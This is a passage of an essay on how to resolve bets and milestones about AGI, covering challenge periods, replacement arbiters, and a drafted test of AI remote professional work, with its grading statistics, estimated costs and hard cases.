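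The committees soon found that this separation prevented them from fixing a rule during a live case, and by February 2026 they were discussing how to regain a limited power to do so. Most members of the governance committee supported the idea. Such a power may be necessary in a market with thousands of unresolved contracts, but the judges of an AGI milestone can usually wait a few weeks for somebody else to decide. If they must change a rule during a case, they should at least do so before they see the result it would affect.

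### When a verdict becomes final

Some errors come to light only after a result is public. If a company submitted a mathematical proof for a milestone and withdrew it the next day after finding a sign error, a two-hour challenge period would already have ended. Other problems take longer to emerge. Epoch AI didn't reveal OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath until weeks after introducing the benchmark.

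A longer challenge period catches more errors, but each extra day catches fewer than the day before. Suppose a verdict has a 10 per cent chance of containing a discoverable error, and half of the remaining errors are found every ten days. If a wrong final verdict would cost $1 million, the first day of waiting prevents an expected loss of about $6,700. After 30 days, another day prevents about $840. If each day of delay costs $500, the best period is about 37 days.

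Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but they suggest a challenge period of weeks for an ordinary milestone, rather than hours or years. It should start when the judges publish their reasons and evidence, because outsiders can't look for errors before then. If a milestone triggers a safety duty, the duty can begin at once and end if a challenge succeeds.

Metaculus can correct an old resolution when it finds a mistake, and recalculating points does little harm. Money that a charity has already spent is much harder to recover, so a neutral holder should keep the stakes of a bet until the challenge period ends. After that, only fraud or a concealed conflict of interest should reopen the verdict, and even those complaints need a deadline, perhaps two years later.

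A milestone also needs a default outcome in case the judges never reach a verdict. In the Kapor–Kurzweil wager, for example, Kapor wins if no computer has passed by the end of 2029. The wager also limits the burden of repeated attempts. Whoever calls for an early test must usually pay for it, and the Long Now Foundation doesn't have to run more than two early tests before the final one.

Cancelling a disputed bet and returning the stakes gives the side that expects to lose a reason to cause confusion. A bettor facing a $20,000 loss would be better off if nobody could agree on a panel. A side that refuses to appoint a judge or hand over evidence should therefore lose by default. Returning the stakes makes more sense when neither side is to blame, for instance if a fire destroys the only recordings of a test.

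Judges can also die, resign or lose interest before a distant deadline. If Kapor or Kurzweil is unavailable, the Long Now Foundation appoints the replacement who best represents his views, using his 2002 essay as a guide. This keeps the committee balanced and prevents either side from stopping the process by staying away.

A group of markets on Manifold had no such arrangement. The person who created *Will we get AGI before 2026?* and similar markets for later years deleted their account, leaving traders with a vague definition and nobody to interpret it. A moderator tried to find new criteria and disclosed that he was betting heavily on no. He suggested copying a market based on a demanding Turing test, although he thought this made a yes more likely than his other option, which required an AI that could replace a remote worker. Several traders objected that a Turing test was irrelevant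 to AGI, and one asked why the criteria should change just because the creator had left.

The moderator was open about his stake and seems to have tried hard to be fair, but he shouldn't have had to choose between definitions that affected his own bets. The creator could have prevented this by naming a successor who had agreed not to trade in the markets.

The parties should name any arbiter or successor before a dispute, while neither side knows whom the choice will help. The parties to the bet on explosive growth still haven't chosen an arbiter, and they would find it much harder to agree on one after a disputed growth figure in 2033. An institution is usually a safer choice than a person for a milestone that may take decades, but institutions can close too, so the rules should name a second one to take over if the first closes.

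## A sample milestone, drafted and tested

One way to test whether rules for tasks, judges and appeals work together is to write a complete milestone and then look for cases where it fails. The example below covers remote professional work, meaning paid work that people can do on a computer from anywhere. It is not an established standard, and another author could reasonably choose different numbers.

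Much of the design comes from two published evaluations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) compared AI models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) explain how they built and graded their index of freelance projects.

| | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | At least one AI system entered in this test can do self-contained remote professional work, in a wide range of occupations, as well as people who do it for a living. | Separate tasks can't show that a system could hold down a whole job. |
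| 2. Comparison group | The comparison group is people with at least four years' paid experience in the occupation. | A beginner's bar and an expert's bar can give opposite verdicts. |
| 3. Frozen system | By 1 March 2028, each entrant gives the organiser a full record of its model version, instructions, harness and tools, and keeps that version running until the verdict is final. | The entrant can't adapt the system to the tasks, and judges can rerun it. |
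| 4. Harness and budget | The system uses one general harness for every task, with no human help and at most $150 and 24 hours per task. | Money and staff can't make up for an ability the system lacks. |
| 5. Occupations | After the freeze, the organiser publicly draws ten occupations from a published list of 40. | Entrants don't know which occupations to prepare for. |
| 6. Tasks | Clients with no tie to any entrant commission 30 new tasks in each occupation, each needing 4 to 40 hours of a professional's time. One professional does each task and another confirms that the result meets the brief. | No system can have seen the tasks, and a person has done every one of them. |
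| 7. Grading | Three graders from the occupation compare the two pieces of work without knowing which is which. The system passes if at least two find that its work meets the brief as well as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. Graders qualify by agreeing on at least 85 per cent of practice cases. | Graders can't favour people or machines if they can't tell them apart. |
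| 8. Pass mark | The system must pass at least 225 of the 300 tasks, and at least 12 of the 30 in every occupation. | The total limits luck, and the minimum stops strong fields from hiding a very weak one. |
| 9. Attempts | Each developer may enter one system, once, and the organiser publishes every result and withdrawal. | Nobody can keep trying until luck produces a pass. |
| 10. Panel | Before the freeze, the organiser names five judges, three appeal judges and substitutes. Each publishes every job, post, shareholding, grant or bet connected with an entrant, a rival or a group that campaigns for either verdict. Anyone with a current tie steps down. | Neither side can choose judges after learning whom they would help. |
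| 11. Vote | The judges vote in secret, discuss the evidence and vote again on whether the entrant and organiser met each of clauses 3 to 9. A yes needs three votes on every clause, and each judge publishes written reasons. | A challenger can see exactly which finding to dispute. |
| 12. Challenge | The judges publish their verdict by 15 September 2028. For the next 35 days, anyone may challenge it by identifying a factual error, a broken clause or an undisclosed tie. | Outsiders need time with the evidence to find mistakes. |
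| 13. Appeal | The appeal judges decide each challenge by majority within 60 days. If a judge hid a tie, the first verdict is void and the appeal judges decide the whole case again. | People shouldn't review their own mistakes. |
| 14. Deadline and default | The answer is no unless a system has a final yes by 31 December 2028. After that, only fraud or a hidden tie can reopen the case, until the end of 2030. | Delay can't leave the question open for ever. |

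### Choices that change the verdict

Clauses 2 to 7 specify what Aguilera Briones calls the "hidden parameters" of a definition, such as which people and which tasks count. Each choice can change the yes-or-no answer.

*Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) shows how much the comparison group can matter. Twelve junior accountants averaged about 37 per cent on simplified accounting tasks, with scores from 0 to about 90 per cent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 per cent on all 20 of its attempts. A milestone set at the accountants' average would have resolved yes in spring 2025, when OpenAI's o3 passed it, while one set at the best accountant's score would probably have taken longer.

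The wording of the pass standard can matter just as much. In 39 per cent of GDPval comparisons, GPT-5's work beat the professional's. But other experts reviewed a sample of its losses and rated only about 29 per cent of them bad or catastrophic. If the sample was typical, at least 80 per cent of GPT-5's work was usable. A milestone requiring only usable work would therefore have been far easier to pass than one requiring the system to win.

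The choice of tasks matters even more, since the same model passed only 1.7 per cent of projects in the Remote Labor Index. Those projects were longer and included much more design, video and 3D work. Under clause 6, the clients largely determine how hard the test is, so the organiser should publish sample briefs before entries close.

Even a system exactly as good as the comparison group won't pass every task. Blind graders would prefer its work as often as the professional's, and would call some pairs equal. If they call a share t of pairs equal, and a client would accept the work, the system passes

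t + (1 − t) ÷ 2 = (1 + t) ÷ 2

of the tasks. The draft assumes that t is 40 per cent, which puts the true bar at 70 per cent. Nobody has measured t for these tasks, so the organiser should check it before the freeze by having two professionals do each of 100 practice tasks.

Graders' mistakes pull every score towards 50 per cent. Two graders in GDPval agreed 71 per cent of the time, which would happen if each was independently right about 82 per cent of the time. The majority verdict of three such graders would be right about 92 per cent of the time. A system whose work deserved to pass 80 per cent of the tasks would then score only about 75 per cent on average, and would miss the draft's pass mark nearly half the time. If graders agree 85 per cent of the time, the same system scores about 79 per cent, which is why clause 7 sets a minimum for grader agreement.

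Mazeika and colleagues reached 94.4 per cent agreement, but nearly all the AI work was failing at the time, and they expected agreement to drop as the work improved. The practice cases should therefore include as many good pieces of work as bad ones.

Keeping the grading blind is also hard. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. The organiser can ask graders to guess which work came from the AI, then publish how often they were right.

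To choose the occupations, the organiser could copy GDPval's method, which starts with the sectors that each contribute over 5 per cent of US GDP and takes the five mostly digital occupations in each with the highest total pay. The organiser shouldn't copy GDPval's list, because OpenAI wrote it and might enter the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI will matter much more in some fields than in others. They leave out government and real estate, and test chip design and quantitative trading instead. That makes sense for tracking where frontier models are most valuable, but a milestone about breadth needs the dull occupations too.

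Clause 1 includes the word "self-contained" because of a limit that *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) identifies in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. Both benchmarks use well-defined tasks, so a high score wouldn't show that AI could take over a whole profession. Real clients often leave out context. When the GDPval team cut its prompts to 42 per cent of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing.

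### How often the draft gives the wrong answer

A system's true rate here depends on what three qualified graders would pass. The table compares a system just below the 70 per cent bar, at 67 per cent, with one clearly above it, at 80 per cent. The table's probabilities are binomial, on the assumption that each system is equally good in every occupation.

| Tasks | Pass mark | 67% system passes (false pass) | 80% system fails (false fail) |
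|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 (75%) | 5% | 9% |
| 300 | 210 (70%) | 15% | under 0.01% |
| 300, as drafted | 225 (75%) | 0.2% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 240 (80%) | under 0.01% | 47% |
| 600 | 450 (75%) | under 0.01% | 0.1% |

Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false fails, while adding tasks reduces both. The draft sets the mark five points above the true bar because a wrong public yes would be hard to retract. As a result, systems only slightly above the bar will often fail. One with a true rate of 75 per cent should pass but would fail 47 per cent of the time.

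These figures are too optimistic because they assume a system is equally good at every occupation, and GDPval's win rates varied a lot between occupations. Suppose a system's true rates across the 40 occupations have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The result then depends partly on which ten occupations are drawn. The false-pass rate rises from 0.2 to about 2 per cent, and the false-fail rate from 1.4 to about 7 per cent.

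Doubling the number of tasks in the same ten occupations would only lower that 7 per cent to about 5. Drawing 30 occupations with ten tasks each would lower it to about 1.6 per cent without adding tasks. A second draft should make this change first, if the organiser can find enough graders in 30 fields. The minimum for each occupation would also have to drop to about three out of ten, because at four out of ten, a system with a true rate of 80 per cent in every occupation would miss the minimum in at least one of them about 3 per cent of the time.

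### What it would cost

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both published the cost of the human work. The best guide to the cost of writing and checking new tasks is the market for training data. Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people in that industry for Epoch AI, who said that a commissioned training task usually costs between $200 and $2,000.

| Item | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
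| Writing and checking 300 briefs | $60,000 | $600,000 | $200 to $2,000 each |
| Professionals' work on 300 tasks | $108,000 | $190,000 | Averages of $361 in GDPval and $633 in the Remote Labor Index |
| 900 gradings | $77,000 | $77,000 | $86 each in GDPval |
| Running the system | $45,000 | $45,000 | The limit in clause 4 |
| Total for one entrant | $290,000 | $912,000 | |

Each further entrant would add about $122,000, because all entrants share the same briefs and professional work. The total excludes pay for the five judges, which would add $50,000 if each worked ten days at $1,000 a day.

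The professionals could cost more than this, because GDPval valued their time at the median wage for their occupation and many of them were well above the median. The Remote Labor Index's graders needed only 11 minutes per piece, compared with 109 in GDPval, but they could reject much of the work at a glance, and work near the pass mark takes longer to judge.

The cost of the briefs is the most uncertain. Two sellers told Barber and Denain that exclusive tasks cost four to five times as much as shared ones, which could raise the high estimate for briefs to about $3 million. The writers could avoid most of that premium by selling the tasks elsewhere after the verdict.

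A test at these prices would be cheap for a contract worth billions, but not for a private bet.

### Four hard cases

The draft settles what happens if a system fails in one occupation or if judges turn out to have hidden ties. It also gives a verdict if a system has been heavily trained or if the strongest system isn't entered, but both cases leave a more important question open.

Suppose first that a developer has trained its system on thousands of similar commissions, which is close to what AI companies already do. Barber and Denain found fast-growing demand for office tasks such as filing expense reports and building spreadsheets. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents* describes a request for work from people's past and current jobs, together with the original instructions. The draft milestone uses the same pairing of a brief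 with a professional's finished work.

Choosing occupations at random doesn't prevent this. A thousand practice tasks for each of the 40 occupations would cost between $8 million and $80 million, at $200 to $2,000 per task. Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on training environments, so a large developer could afford to prepare for the whole list.

If the system passes, the draft correctly answers yes to the claim in clause 1, because a system that does new commissions to a professional standard can do the work, however it learned. But a pass doesn't show whether the system could learn an occupation it had never practised, which many people would require of AGI. The organiser could test that separately by adding a few occupations that aren't on the published list.

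Clause 6 also needs a tighter definition of a tie. Some companies that run evaluations also sell training tasks. Barber and Denain name Mercor, which published Barton's study of accountants, as one of these sellers. Such a company might supply the organiser with tasks resembling those it had already sold to an entrant, so it shouldn't write any of the milestone's tasks.

Suppose a system passes 27 of 30 tasks in each of nine occupations but only 3 of 30 in the tenth. Its total of 246 is well above the pass mark, but it misses the minimum of 12 in the tenth occupation, so the milestone resolves to no. Such uneven results are plausible, since Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart even when given many examples of Epoch's house style.

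Some people would call a system that meets the minimum in nine of the ten occupations AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) uses a definition that requires an AI to match most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and nine out of ten occupations is most of them. He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in some areas. The draft is stricter and requires a system to meet the minimum in every occupation. An author who prefers Mollick's definition could let a system miss the minimum in one occupation, but should decide that before the draw.

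Drawing occupations by lot also affects how strict the rule is in practice. If a system is hopeless at four of the 40 occupations, a draw of ten misses all four about 30 per cent of the time, and the system could get a yes without anyone seeing its weakness. Drawing more occupations would also reduce this risk.

For the third case, suppose an engineer restarts a system during one task. The judges vote three to two that this wasn't human help, so the system passes. A week later, a newspaper reports that one judge owns stock options in the developer and another advises a rival, and neither had disclosed this.

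Clause 13 cancels the verdict, however the two judges voted, and the appeal judges decide the case again. Removing only the two judges' votes would not undo whatever they said during the discussion. It could also change the result. If both had voted yes, the count would become two to one against. If both had voted no, it would become three to nil in favour. If they had split, it would become two to one in favour, which is short of the three votes that clause 11 requires.

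Britain's highest court did much the same in 1998. The House of Lords ruled by three to two that Augusto Pinochet, the former ruler of Chile, wasn't immune from criminal proceedings. It set that decision aside 22 days later because of an appearance of bias, according to the International Crimes Database. Lord Hoffmann, one of the majority, was a director of a charity controlled by Amnesty International, which had argued in the case for Pinochet's extradition. Statewatch's *UK* reports that this role disqualified him automatically and that the Lords ordered a new hearing before a different panel.

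Hoffmann's tie was a post with a campaigning organisation, so a rule covering only shares and jobs at AI companies would have missed it. Clause 10 covers such posts but not friendships, so if a judge turned out to be an entrant's close friend, the appeal judges would have to decide whether that counted.

Finally, suppose the company that built the world's strongest system keeps it internal. Clause 1 covers only systems entered in the test, so if no entrant passes, the answer is clearly no, even if a system outside the test has the capability. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution came from an internal model. ARC Prize has a similar gap because its policy is to test public models.

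The draft lets developers enter unreleased systems, but they have little reason to, because a failure would be public and they get only one attempt. Someone betting on whether such a system exists anywhere would need a different milestone, and would probably have to wait for the developer to publish its evidence. A regulator could make entry compulsory for any model above a certain size and treat a refusal as a yes.
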